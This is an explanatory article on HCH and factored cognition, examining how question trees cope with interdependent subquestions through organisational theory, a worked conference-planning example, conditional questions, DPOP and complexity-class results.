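# Interdependent subquestions in factored cognition and HCH question trees

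## What is an HCH question tree, and what does it mean for subquestions to depend on each other?

HCH is an idealised procedure for answering questions. A person splits a question into smaller ones, passes those to copies of themselves, and combines the replies into an answer. Each copy can do the same with its own question, so the questions form a tree. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend, use HCH to think about what a large number of small pieces of human reasoning could achieve together. Factored cognition is the research programme that tries out such splitting in practice, with people and language models.

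The procedure works best when each person can answer their part without knowing how the other parts are going, but a lot of real work isn't like that. Since the 1960s, organisation theorists have studied how people coordinate when one person's job depends on another's, and their distinctions apply fairly directly to question trees.

### Hugh and his copies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first published the definition of HCH in January 2016. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), his repost of the definition on the forum LessWrong, describes a human called Hugh who has access to a question-answering machine. Given a question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he had access to that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive,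 like the procedure.

Each person in the resulting tree is a node. The root questioner, at the top, has the original question and gives the final answer. A node that asks a subquestion is the parent of the node that answers it, and two nodes with the same parent are siblings.

HCH can't be built literally. In a comment under Christiano's post, Rafael Harth points out that it needs infinitely many copies of a human *h* and a clock that stops for each copy while it waits for replies. He also notes that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, *h* and the time *t* that each copy has to think. Christiano offered HCH as an ideal to approximate. He called it the best way he had at the time to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

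One problem is that the questions may never stop. Richard Kennaway, another commenter, observed that if Hugh responds to a question by handing it to the machine, every copy does the same and no one ever does any work. A third commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh can avoid this by answering whatever he can and splitting a question only when it is too complicated for him. Kennaway himself proposed letting Hugh ask only questions that are "smaller" than the one he received, in some ordering where questions can't keep getting smaller forever. Christiano agreed that the point matters. If the chain of questions never ends, he wrote, knowing everything about Hugh still doesn't determine what HCH answers, because a whole class of behaviours fits the definition equally well. Another commenter, cousin_it, gave an unpleasant example, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning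 the same answer.

### A tree that multiplies

A small case in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* shows the procedure at work. Ought is a research organisation that ran many of the early experiments on factored cognition. In its example the root questioner receives "What is 351 * 5019?" and sees a workspace with three parts: the question, a list of the subquestions asked so far with their answers, and a space for the reply. One subquestion is "What is 300 * 5019?". The obvious way to complete the split gives this tree:

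- What is 351 × 5019? *Answer: 1,761,669*
  - What is 300 × 5019? *Answer: 1,505,700*
    - What is 3 × 5019? *Answer: 15,057*
  - What is 50 × 5019? *Answer: 250,950*
  - What is 1 × 5019? *Answer: 5,019*

The root questioner adds three numbers and replies. The person who works out 50 × 5019 doesn't know that the number 351 is involved or that anyone else is multiplying. This is a context-free call, meaning that the worker sees only the text of their own question and not the rest of the tree.

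Ought also writes the procedure as a function, which makes it finite. Let *H* be a human worker with 15 minutes, *x* the task, and *n* the largest number of calls to *H* that the whole tree may make. Then

*f*(*x*, *n*) = *H*(*x*, *H*<sub>limit *n*</sub>)

which says that a worker receives the task together with the ability to call other workers, up to the limit. HCH is the case where *n* has no bound. In the finite version a node that asks a subquestion also decides how much of its remaining budget the answer may use, and gets back whatever the subtree did not spend. The multiplication above takes five calls, counting the root's.

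Multiplication is an easy case because its subquestions don't depend on each other. The correct answer to 50 × 5019 is the same whatever the worker on 300 × 5019 reports.

### What the trees were for

Alignment researchers wanted question trees as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor check unaided. Christiano and Amodei, writing for OpenAI, describe this as the aim of iterated amplification. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. In it, you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also get 15 minutes but run so fast that you see their answers immediately. You can now do much more than you could alone. Next, each of those assistants gets 100 assistants of its own. Iterated amplification replaces the imaginary assistants with copies of an AI model. A human answers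 questions with the model's help, a new model learns to imitate the human and helpers together (a step called distillation), and the new model becomes the helper for the next round. After several rounds, the model stands in for a deep tree that nobody had to run. Because the model learns to give the tree's answers, this training doesn't teach it to solve problems on which the tree fails.

This description simplifies the proposal. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a long explanation of Christiano's programme, calls it a common misconception that the method consists entirely of imitation. It says that most of the assurance that the model stays aligned would come from reinforcement learning, in which the human and their helpers reward the new model's actions and question it about its reasons. This changes how the model learns, but the people and models judging it still work by splitting questions,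 so the method still depends on the tree. Christiano also noted that any buildable version of HCH can be no more capable than its underlying learning algorithm, and he did not know whether it would match that algorithm.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

The programme depends on an empirical assumption, usually called the factored cognition hypothesis, that people can break hard cognitive tasks down, level by level, into small pieces that workers can each do without knowing the whole task. In a modest version of the hypothesis, the tree can match what one capable person could do with plenty of time, on nearly every task that matters. A bolder version is that a large enough tree can outperform any other systematic way of solving problems.

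Reasonable people can disagree widely on this, as an exchange under Christiano's post shows. Cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that a tree could solve if each human had one day, ten queries, and ten levels. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days of labour. Christiano guessed that the hardest problem was roughly getting from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could pass references to data, and added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent even in calculus. Neither had evidence to offer. They disagreed about whether learning that one person normally builds up over years is still possible when the work is split into single days and passed on in writing, which the total amount of labour doesn't settle.

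The hypothesis requires each subtask to be self-contained in two ways. First, the text of the question, plus any data it refers to, must determine what counts as a right answer. Second, a worker with limited time and a limited number of subquestions must be able to find that answer. Ought qualifies the first requirement by describing contributions as "mostly context-free" and tasks as "mostly independent", and much of the difficulty comes from the context and dependence that remain.

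A worker can't read a list of a million items in 15 minutes, let alone copy it into a question. Ought deals with this through pointers, short references that a worker can pass along without opening, or open one piece at a time. Pointers let a question refer to a whole book, so size alone is less of an obstacle than it seems.

Missing context is a more serious problem. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of an operator who wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of helpers proposes the subgoal of raising the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know what the subgoal is for, competently pursues it by counting every view three times. The parent can fix this particular failure by stating the subgoal's purpose in the question, because the parent knows the purpose and merely left it out. The same fix works for any fact the parent already has. If two workers are planning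 the food and the music for a party, and both need to know that the host will spend £500 on food and £200 on music, the parent can put both figures in both questions, and the workers can again work independently.

Despite these costs, isolating the workers helps produce training data and makes the reasoning easier to trust. Ought knew of no other concrete way to turn thinking into something a machine can imitate than to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. On trust, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* compares two ways of having a language model split a question. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes the subquestions and their answers in one continuous text, with the original question in view. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a new context, which is the context-free call again with a model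 in the human's place. According to the paper, this separation makes the written reasoning a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer, because there is less opportunity for something in the original question to influence a sub-answer without the written reasoning showing it. A designer who relaxes the isolation therefore loses some of these benefits.

HCH has two versions, which differ in how isolated the nodes are. In weak HCH, a node is asked once, answers once and disappears. In strong HCH, a parent can consult the same node again, and messages can include references to other nodes. Authors call both versions "HCH", which regularly causes confusion. Many readers take the name to mean the weak version, while Christiano came to use it for the strong one. Taken literally, the 2016 definition describes weak HCH, because the machine's answer depends only on the question.

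### Three kinds of interdependence

The vocabulary for dependence between pieces of work comes from the sociologist James D. Thompson. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), he sorted the work of organisations by how its parts depend on one another and paired each kind of dependence with a way of coordinating it. Renovating a house involves every kind of dependence he identified.

Parts have pooled interdependence when they contribute separately to a common result and need nothing from each other. Suppose three people each paint a different bedroom. The house isn't finished until all three are done, but no painter has to wait for another or ask them anything. Standard rules are enough to coordinate them, such as using the same white paint, applying two coats and taping over the sockets.

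In sequential interdependence, one task depends on another but not the reverse. A painter can't start on a wall until the plasterer has finished it, but the plasterer needs nothing from the painter. People coordinate such work by planning and scheduling it, and if the plasterer is late, they move the painter to a later day.

In reciprocal interdependence, the right output for each part depends on the other's output. The cabinet-maker's best layout for the kitchen depends on where the plumber can run water and waste pipes, and the plumber's best route for the pipes depends on where the cabinet-maker wants the sink and dishwasher. Neither can settle their plan first without guessing at the other's. Thompson's answer for such cases was mutual adjustment, in which workers exchange information as they go and revise their parts in response. Here, the cabinet-maker and plumber would compare their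 plans and change both until they fit.

*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026), an analysis that builds on Thompson's scheme, describes mutual adjustment as the most demanding of these forms of coordination. It also reports that Thompson found most interdependence to be pooled or sequential, with the reciprocal kind concentrated at critical points where an organisation has to fit its parts together. If cognitive work follows a similar pattern, a question tree could handle most of a large problem and still fail at the few points on which the rest depends. Thompson was writing about organisations, so whether cognitive work does follow this pattern is an empirical question.

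Thompson expected organisations to group jobs in a way that keeps coordination costs down. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists his book's claims, and those on structure rank the ways of doing this. Organisations first place reciprocally interdependent jobs next to one another, in a small local group with some freedom to run itself. They group jobs by sequence only where there is no reciprocal interdependence, and only where there is neither do they put similar jobs together and rely on standard procedures. If reciprocal links extend beyond a group, the organisation joins the groups concerned into a larger one and assigns any links that still remain to a task force or project team.

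### Fitting the kinds of work to the tree

Two of Thompson's categories apply naturally to the tree. Siblings that never communicate are doing pooled work. The top level of the multiplication is a pure example, since workers find three products separately and the root adds them. A parent can also set standard rules by writing the same instructions into every question, such as "give the answer in pounds, rounded to the nearest ten", so that the answers fit together even though no worker has seen another's.

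For sequential work the parent asks one question, waits, and puts the answer into the text of the next. The node that received 300 × 5019 could do this by asking for 3 × 5019, getting 15,057, and then asking for 15,057 × 100. The second worker depends on the first but needn't know that the first exists. The parent does the scheduling, simply by choosing the order in which to ask. Ought describes a plainer arrangement in the same spirit, a chain without branches in which each worker receives the problem, the number of calls left and the notes of the worker before. For three calls it reads

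*f*(*x*, 3) = *H*(*x*, 0, *H*(*x*, 1, *H*(*x*, 2, "init")))

where the innermost worker goes first and starts from an empty page. A later worker can use or correct what an earlier one wrote, but by then the earlier worker has gone and can't respond.

In the kitchen example, the root questioner asks one node where the cabinets should go and another where the pipes should run. The two workers can't communicate in weak HCH, and neither question can be settled first because each needs information that only the other's answer could supply. In the YouTube case, the parent had the missing fact and failed to write it down, but here the parent doesn't have it either, since nobody will know where the sink goes until someone has thought about the cabinets and the pipes together.

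Any worker may ask any question, so the one planning the cabinets could ask a copy of their own about the pipes. That copy would need to know about the cabinets, so it would ask about them in turn. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Vaniver foresaw loops of this sort, in which A depends on B, B on C, and C on A, and suggested that Hugh pass down a record of all the questions above the current one. A worker with this record can notice the loop and stop, but still won't know where the sink goes. If the chain of questions never ends, then by Christiano's own account the definition of HCH no longer determines an answer.

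One easy solution, close to Thompson's, is to give both questions to a single node, which can go back and forth between them. That is enough for a small kitchen. But in factored cognition no worker is supposed to need more than a small piece of the problem, and for a large building the structure and the services would each fill a tree of their own. In a tightly connected problem, merging every pair of questions that depend on each other would eventually give one node the whole problem.

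A tree can still do reciprocal work in principle. Ought points out that recursion with pointers is computationally universal, so the workers could carry out any procedure a computer can, including one that reconciles two plans. But someone would have to devise that procedure and break it into questions that each make sense to a person who sees nothing else. The plumber and the cabinet-maker can normally reconcile their plans by talking, but in the tree they are siblings, and siblings in weak HCH cannot talk to each other.

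## What goes wrong when two subquestions each need the other's answer?

A small planning problem shows the difficulty, and you can check all nine possible plans by hand. Suppose the root questioner has to organise a conference on a budget of 100, choosing one of three venues and one of three programmes. Each option has a cost and a value, and a plan's value is the sum of its venue's value and its programme's value.

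| | Cost | Value | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small venue | 30 | 4 | none |
| Medium venue | 50 | 8 | none |
| Large venue | 80 | 10 | none |
| Basic programme | 20 | 2 | none |
| Good programme | 50 | 8 | at least the medium venue |
| Star programme | 60 | 9 | the large venue |

The best workable plan is the medium venue with the good programme, which uses the whole budget and is worth 16. One person with this table would find it in a minute or two. The problem arises when the root asks one worker to choose the venue and another to choose the programme.

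### Two ways of asking

The simplest split is to ask one worker "Which of these venues is the best we can afford with 100?" and another the same question about the programmes. The venue worker chooses the large venue for 80. The programme worker chooses the star programme for 60 and assumes that someone else will find a suitable room, which brings the total to 140 on a budget of 100.

Each worker gave the right answer to the question they received, and more care or time would not have changed their answers. This is a problem for HCH, where the usual way to get a better answer is to add more thinking. The root can still see that the plan has failed if it adds 80 and 60.

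The root could instead ask one question first and include the answer in the other, which is how a tree handles sequential work. If it asks about the venue first, the answer is the large venue, and the root tells the programme worker that 20 remains. That buys only the basic programme, so the plan is worth 12. The plan costs exactly 100 and the programme suits the venue, so the root has no sign that a plan worth 16 was available.

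Starting with the programme fails more obviously. The answer is the star programme, which leaves 40 for a venue. That is enough only for the small venue, but the star programme needs the large one. The root now has to withdraw "star", even though it was a correct answer to the question as asked. In weak HCH the worker who gave it is gone, so the root must write a new question that rules it out. With these numbers, the second attempt produces the good programme and then the medium venue. The root ends up with a better plan than if it had started with the venue, because that order seemed to work and gave it no reason to try again.

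Neither conference worker can simply go first, as the plasterer could, because the best venue and the best programme depend on each other.

### Money and fit

The conference has two sources of mutual dependence, and workers need different information to handle each. One is the shared budget, which would be the only source if any programme could run in any venue. In that case, the isolated workers would still choose large and star and overspend by 40. If the budget rose to 140, both of their answers would be right, and the plan would be worth 19. A shared resource makes questions depend on each other only when there isn't enough of it for everyone's first choice. To allow for this dependence, a worker needs only one number, the amount the other worker will leave them.

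The other source is that the parts have to fit together. Suppose the venue worker has a budget of 50 and the programme worker has a separate budget of 60. They choose the medium venue and the star programme. Both choices are within budget, but the star programme needs the large venue. Knowing how much the other worker has spent doesn't prevent this, because each needs to know which option the other has chosen. The venue requirement restricts both workers, since choosing the star programme rules out the medium venue, and vice versa. The sink and the pipes in the kitchen depended on each other in this way.

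The parent planning the party could put known spending figures into each question, but the conference root would have to guess a split. Giving 50 to each worker happens to produce the best plan. Giving 40 to the venue and 60 to the programme produces the small venue with the star programme, which costs only 90 but doesn't work. The root can't tell in advance which split to use, because the right split depends on the answers that the split is supposed to help produce.

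Two branches can also rely on the same thing without this kind of trouble. In the discussion under paulfchristiano's post, Vaniver describes Hugh trying to prove a mathematical conjecture. Hugh decides that he could prove it if he had three smaller results, or lemmas, and gives each to a copy, who may ask for further lemmas. Vaniver points out that the tree could prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. That wastes a lot of work, but the branches don't conflict, because using a lemma in one proof doesn't leave less of it for another, whereas money spent on a venue is no longer available for the programme.

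### Questions that go round in a circle

Two questions can also depend on each other because each answer is defined by the other. For example, the conference might invite two speakers, Ada and Ben, who each agree to speak if the other does and to stay home otherwise. A worker asked "Will Ada speak?" has to find out whether Ben will, and a worker asked about Ben has to find out whether Ada will.

Write *a* for the answer about Ada and *b* for the answer about Ben. The two conditions are

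*a* = *b* and *b* = *a*

and they have two solutions. Either both speak or neither does, and nothing in the questions favours one over the other.

This is a problem for the definition of HCH itself. Suppose Hugh's machine answers "yes" to both questions. When Hugh is asked about Ada, he asks the machine about Ben, hears "yes", and answers "yes", so the machine has imitated him perfectly. But by the same reasoning, a machine that answers "no" to both questions also imitates him perfectly. Both machines satisfy the definition, yet they give opposite answers about who is coming to the conference.

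Two subquestions that each need the other's answer form a chain of questions that never ends, so Christiano's warning about questions that aren't well-founded applies to them. In a comment on his post, cousin_it asked whether a practical approximation of HCH would settle on the right solution when several were possible. Christiano replied that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer". He thought that if a bad solution exists, someone has to do the work of ruling it out.

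A loop may also have no solution. If Ada will speak exactly when Ben does, but Ben will speak exactly when Ada doesn't, no pair of yes-or-no answers is consistent.

The venue and programme workers can create the same kind of loop as the cabinet planner, by asking copies about each other's choices. Two plans are consistent with this loop:

- **Medium venue, good programme (value 16).** With the medium venue booked, 50 remains and the good programme is the best choice. With the good programme booked, 50 remains and the medium venue is the best choice.
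- **Large venue, basic programme (value 12).** With the large venue booked, 20 remains and only the basic programme is affordable. With the basic programme booked, 80 remains and the large venue is the best choice.

In either plan, a worker who checks their choice against the other worker's will find nothing to improve, so both would have to change their choices to get from the worse plan to the better one. Agreement between their choices is therefore weak evidence that a tree has found the best plan.

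The root can choose between these plans once someone has presented both, because the organisers decide the venue and programme. But the root can't choose whether Ada and Ben come. That is a fact about them, and the questions don't contain enough information to settle it, so someone will have to phone one of them.

Vaniver also suggested that a worker who spots the loop from Vaniver's record of earlier questions could report that they don't know how to make progress. The parent then learns that the two questions depend on each other and can ask something else, but still doesn't know which of the consistent answers to use.

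A limit on the number of calls, like the one in Ought's finite version of the procedure, also ends the loop and makes the answer definite. But the last worker has no calls left and must answer unaided, so the person who knows least about the plan in effect chooses it. If this worker is choosing a venue and guesses "medium", the worker above them picks the good programme, the next worker up picks the medium venue to go with it, and the best plan reaches the root. If the guess is "large", the plan that reaches the root is a large venue with a basic programme. A guess of "small" leads to the same plan, because the next worker picks the basic programme and the one after that picks the large venue.

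### What counts as a subproblem?

These failures might come from the conference problem itself or from how the root split it into a venue question and a programme question. Knowing what makes a good split would help us tell which. In "Hiding Complexity", the post just before his *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) tries to work out what distinguishes a subproblem from an arbitrary part of a large problem.

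His answer is the length of the solution, where "solution" means all the information about the subproblem that matters for solving the whole. His example is someone looking for the best move in a game of chess. If they think about the position for an hour, they learn many things that they couldn't summarise briefly. If they investigate whether one particular bishop move is any good, the result may be just that the move is terrible, and they can then forget the analysis, which could be long. On this account, a good decomposition hides a lot of complexity in this way.

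Harth also uses the example of a program with 900,000 lines of code. If an amateur can write 50 working lines in an hour, a hundred amateurs working 30 hours a week should finish in six weeks. He thinks this estimate is too low by a factor of at least 20, because every piece gets harder to write as the project around it grows. If the program instead divides into three parts of 300,000 lines, connected by interfaces (short specifications of how one part relates to another), each team can ignore almost everything the other teams do. Its job is only slightly harder than writing a separate program of that size. He acknowledges that real projects seldom divide so neatly, and that finding the division is part of the work.

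The worker's answer to the venue question, "large", leaves out most of what matters for the whole problem, even though the question looks excellent by this measure because its answer is a single word. To find the best plan, the root also needs to know that the medium venue costs 30 less, is worth only 2 less, and can host the good programme. The solution in Harth's sense is longer than the worker's answer because it includes the cost and value of every venue that might end up in the plan.

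Solution length alone doesn't settle whether two questions depend on each other, though. A commenter on "Hiding Complexity" raised the case of two workers who each calculate a long string of symbols, which the parent then combines by a simple rule. The split seems reasonable even though both solutions are long. Harth replied that giving one worker the first half of both strings and the other worker the second half would halve the length of each solution. He also conceded that the post might not be quite right. The example is a case of pooled interdependence, because neither worker needs any part of the other's string. Mutual dependence is a matter of how much one worker must know about the other's work to do their own. In the conference example, each worker must know at least the other's choice and what it costs.

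### Giving both choices to one worker

As with the small kitchen, the root can give both choices to one worker, here by separating the job of finding things out from the job of choosing:

- Which venue and programme should we choose with a budget of 100? *Answer: medium and good, value 16*
  - What does each venue cost, and what is it worth?
  - What does each programme cost, what is it worth, and which venue does it need?

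The workers at the bottom don't depend on each other. For example, the price of the large venue is 80 whatever the programmes cost. The worker above them receives both lists and makes both choices. Of the nine possible plans, three cost more than 100, and two of the remaining six put a programme in a venue too small for it. That leaves four workable plans, worth 6, 10, 12 and 16, and the worker picks the one worth 16.

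The budget and the requirements are the same as before, because they are part of the problem however it is divided. The division determines whether a limit falls between two workers, who then each need something from the other, or within the job of one worker, who can take it into account. Mutual dependence between nodes is therefore partly a result of how the root divided the question. When a tree fails in this way, it is worth looking for another division before concluding that the problem can't be divided.

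However, the root may not know enough at the start to find that cut. The table in this example lists every requirement, but the organiser of a real conference might not learn that the star programme needs the large venue until a worker has read the speakers' contracts, after the root has already split the question. Harth told another commenter that people often don't know how to decompose a topic well until they have thought about it a lot. A root with 15 minutes may not have time to do that.

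The joined job can also become too large for one worker. Suppose the organisers must choose a hotel, a date, a caterer and so on, with three options for each, and every choice affects the others. Two decisions give 9 combinations, six give 729 and seven give 2,187. A worker who checks one combination per second would need just over 12 minutes for six decisions, more than 36 minutes for seven and over 16 hours for ten.

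A sensible worker would skip some combinations. For example, once they see that the large venue leaves only 20, they can ignore every programme that costs more than 20. Such shortcuts help a lot in some problems and very little in others. The worker could also give the combinations to copies, since "Does this plan work, and what is it worth?" is a self-contained question, but then the number of calls grows as fast as the number of combinations.

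On a job as large as the large building, the worker would run out of time before comparing anything. Pointers don't help much if the worker has to open most of them to see whether two designs fit. The root then has to keep the questions separate and pass information between them some other way, either by asking what would be best under each possible choice or by letting workers revise their answers.

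## Can the root solve the problem by asking conditional questions?

The conference root can find the best plan without letting its workers talk to each other. It asks about the programme three times, once for each venue, and writes the venue into the question. One version reads: "If we book the medium venue, which leaves 50, what is the best programme we can run there, and what is the whole plan worth?" Three workers, none of whom knows about the others, give these answers:

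| If the venue is | Money left | Best programme | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 | Basic | 6 |
| Medium | 50 | Good | 16 |
| Large | 20 | Basic | 12 |

The root compares the totals and picks the medium venue with the good programme.

Each of these is a conditional question, which fixes the value of a shared quantity. A shared quantity is a fact or choice that the right answers to two or more subquestions depend on, and here it is the venue. When the root asked for the best programme without naming a venue, it later had to withdraw the answer "star". It never has to withdraw "if medium, then good", because that is true whichever venue it books. In Thompson's terms, the root has turned reciprocal interdependence into pooled interdependence, which siblings can handle without communicating. Weak HCH can therefore handle reciprocal interdependence in principle.

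The shared quantity can be just part of each answer. A kitchen layout involves hundreds of details, but the plumber may only need to know where the sink goes. If the sink could go in five places, the root asks the cabinet worker and the plumber about each place, ten questions in all, and picks the one with the best combined result. The method suits problems in which each part is long but shares only a little information with the others, such as the interfaces in Harth's example of the large program.

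Naming the venue makes each question self-contained, so its text determines the right answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of isolation on such subproblems by comparing models that read everything written so far with models that see only the current subproblem. On test problems like the training ones, the models that read everything matched the isolated models once they had enough data. On somewhat longer problems, their accuracy fell sharply, while the isolated models stayed accurate. One reason was that a model that reads everything can learn to copy a nearby number that happened to match the answer during training.

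Conditional questions also partly help with circular definitions. With the two speakers, the root can ask "If Ben speaks, will Ada?" and "If Ben stays home, will Ada?", and then ask the same questions with the names swapped. From the four answers, the root can work out which outcomes, if any, are consistent, which it couldn't learn from an endless chain of questions. If more than one outcome is consistent, the answers don't determine which is true.

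### What the questions cost

If a branch of the tree depends on *c* shared quantities, each with *m* possible settings, the root has to ask that branch *m*<sup>*c*</sup> questions, one for each combination. The conference had one shared quantity with three settings, so it needed 3<sup>1</sup> = 3 questions. Ten shared quantities with three settings each would require 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049. At 15 minutes per question, a single branch would take one person more than seven years of full-time work.

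The number of shared quantities matters less than how they connect. Imagine eleven teams that each design one section of a railway line. Neighbouring teams have to agree on the height at which their tracks meet, and each of the ten joins can be low, medium or high. There are again ten shared quantities with three settings each, and 59,049 ways to set them all. But the team at either end depends on one join, so the root asks it 3 questions. Each of the nine teams in between depends on two joins and gets 9 questions, such as "If the line enters your section low and leaves it high, what is the cheapest design?" In total the root asks

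2 × 3 + 9 × 9 = 87 questions.

The root then has to combine the answers, which it can do starting from one end of the line. For each height of the second join, it tries the three heights of the first join, adds the costs of sections 1 and 2, and keeps the lowest total. It can then treat those two sections as a single section with three possible costs. It combines this with section 3 in the same way, and so on down the line. This takes 84 additions, and the root never has to look at more than 12 costs at once.

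The number of calls grows large again if the root delegates the same problem in a way that looks equally sensible. Suppose the root designs section 1 and asks, for each height of the first join, what the rest of the line would cost. Each worker who gets one of these questions designs section 2 and asks the same thing about the line from section 3 onwards. That makes 3 questions about the line from section 2, then 9 about the line from section 3, and eventually 59,049 about section 11. The tree makes 88,572 calls, although it contains only 30 different questions. Vaniver's mathematicians, who kept proving the same lemma in different branches, had this problem too. Storing and reusing each answer (memoization) would remove the repeats, but workers who see only their own question can't do that themselves.

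### Passing tables up a tree

Computer scientists use treewidth to measure how tightly a set of decisions is connected. To define it, we draw a dot for each decision and a line between any two that directly affect each other, then remove the dots one at a time. Before removing a decision, we record the best result it allows for every combination of its neighbours' settings. Those neighbours now appear in the same table, so we draw lines between any that weren't already linked. The induced width of a removal order is the largest number of neighbours any dot has when we remove it, and the treewidth is the smallest induced width of any order.

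For the railway, the dots are the joins, and they form a chain. If you remove them in order from one end, each has one neighbour when you remove it, so the width is 1. If the line were a closed loop, the width would be 2. If one branch depends on all ten quantities, every dot is connected to the other nine, and the width is 9. Removing a decision with *w* neighbours means comparing *m*<sup>*w*+1</sup> combinations, which is 9 for the railway and 59,049 for the branch that depends on everything, as before.

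Petcu and Faltings (2005), in *A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*, built an algorithm on this idea. DPOP, short for distributed pseudotree optimization procedure, is for groups of agents who each control one decision and want the best total result. It has three stages:

1. The agents arrange themselves in a tree. If two decisions directly affect each other, one of the agents must be somewhere above the other, so no direct link ever runs between separate branches.
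2. Starting from the bottom, each agent sends its parent a table showing the best total that its part of the tree can reach for each setting of the parent's decision. If a decision further up also matters, the table gets an extra dimension for it. That dimension disappears when the table reaches the agent who makes the decision.
3. The agent at the top chooses its best setting and sends the choice down, and each agent below picks the matching entry from the table it worked out earlier.

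The original conference split broke the rule in stage 1 because the root made the venue and the programme sibling subquestions, even though they directly affect each other. Conditional questions move the choice of venue up to the root, above the programme workers.

With *n* agents, DPOP sends only *n* − 1 tables, but the largest table grows exponentially with the induced width. On a loop of *n* decisions, no table needs more than *m*<sup>2</sup> entries, however long the loop is. A search that tries settings one by one and backs up when it fails can take time exponential in *n* on the same loop. In early tests on assigning sensors to targets, Petcu and Faltings found optimal solutions on a grid of 400 sensors with up to 40 targets. An earlier algorithm that was also guaranteed to find a solution if one existed handled 100 sensors and at most 18 targets.

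A question tree can't copy DPOP exactly, because DPOP's agents persist and remember which choice produced each entry in their tables, and nodes in weak HCH don't. A node's answer must therefore include the choice as well as its value, or the root must ask again after settling the shared quantities. A worker with 15 minutes also can't read a table with thousands of entries. When messages must be short, Petcu and Faltings suggest that the agent higher up ask for the values one setting at a time, which is the same as asking conditional questions. Each message is then small, but the total work stays the same.

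Rough estimates can sometimes reduce the number of questions the root has to ask. Once the conference root knows that the medium venue allows a plan worth 16, it can skip the small venue, which is worth 4 and could reach at most 13 even with the star programme. It still has to ask about the large venue, because that venue (10) and the star programme (9) would together be worth 19. In a tightly connected problem where many combinations look about equally good, rough estimates may eliminate almost no questions.

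### Guessing the midpoint

A shared quantity can also be a place that two halves of a journey have in common. Suppose a network has ten locations, with direct steps between some of them, and someone asks whether you can get from *s* to *t* in at most 8 steps. The root can split the journey at some midpoint *u*:

- Can you get from *s* to *t* in at most 8 steps?
  - Can you get from *s* to *u* in at most 4 steps?
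  - Can you get from *u* to *t* in at most 4 steps?

The two halves of the journey depend on each other. If one worker picks a midpoint that is easy to reach from *s* and the other picks one from which *t* is easy to reach, their routes may never meet. The root therefore picks a midpoint *u*, includes it in both questions, and repeats this for every possible *u*. The journey is possible if both answers are "yes" for at least one *u*.

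With ten midpoints and two questions for each, the root asks up to 20 questions. Each worker splits a 4-step journey into 2-step journeys in the same way, and the next workers split those into single steps. The bottom level has up to 20<sup>3</sup> = 8,000 questions, each asking whether two named locations are the same or have a direct step between them. This is very wasteful because ten locations allow only 100 different questions of this kind, so the rest are repeats. But the tree has only three levels below the root, and every question fits on one line. Doubling the length of the journey adds only one more level.

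Walter Savitch used this recursion in 1970 to prove a theorem about computer memory, and it explains how much a fairly shallow question tree can do. The explanation uses three standard classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time, at most 2 raised to a polynomial in *n*. Everything in P is in PSPACE, and everything in PSPACE is in EXP. Most researchers believe that all three classes are different, but the only proven difference is between P and EXP.

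A computer with 100 bits of memory has at most 2<sup>100</sup> possible states. If it ever reaches the state that means "yes", it does so within 2<sup>100</sup> steps, because by then it would otherwise have returned to an earlier state and would keep repeating the same states. So asking whether it outputs "yes" is the same as asking whether it gets from its first state to its "yes" state in at most 2<sup>100</sup> steps. That is about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, but splitting the run in half 100 times reduces it to single steps. Each question only has to include two memory states and a number of steps.

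No worker can try 2<sup>100</sup> midpoints in a reasonable time, so workers can divide the search by asking "Is there a suitable midpoint whose first bit is 0?" and "Is there one whose first bit is 1?", then fixing one more bit at each level. This adds about 100 levels to each halving, so the whole tree has about 10,000 levels. In general, a problem that needs *S* bits of memory takes about *S*<sup>2</sup> levels, and if *S* is polynomial in *n*, so is *S*<sup>2</sup>. Trees of polynomial depth, whose nodes each work for polynomial time, can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

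Question trees can't solve problems outside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, as long as every node keeps within the same polynomial limit. An ordinary computer could work through such a tree one branch at a time and keep only the notes of the nodes between the root and its current position, which takes a polynomial amount of memory.

This result doesn't account for the number of nodes in the tree. For the 100-bit computer, the tree could have 2<sup>10,100</sup> questions at the bottom. The 59,049 questions about ten shared quantities are not a problem by this standard, because a tree can fix one quantity per level and finish in ten levels. HCH, as Christiano defined it, allows trees of any size, but a project with a budget has to pay for every call.

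### Claims about HCH and complexity classes

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) brought this kind of analysis into alignment research with *AI safety via debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They modeled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and found that debate would solve the problems in PSPACE if both sides played perfectly. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger extended the analysis to other proposals, including HCH. He says a proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a polynomial-time strategy under which a perfectly trained model gives the right answer.

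Hubinger first showed that weak HCH accesses PSPACE. In his proof, each node receives a snapshot of a computer's memory, carries out one step of the computation, and hands the new snapshot to the next node. The last node passes the answer back up the chain. The argument works, but it needs one node for every step, and a computer with *S* bits of memory can run for up to 2<sup>*S*</sup> steps. Savitch's recursion reaches the same class with about *S*<sup>2</sup> levels, so the PSPACE claim doesn't depend on such a deep tree.

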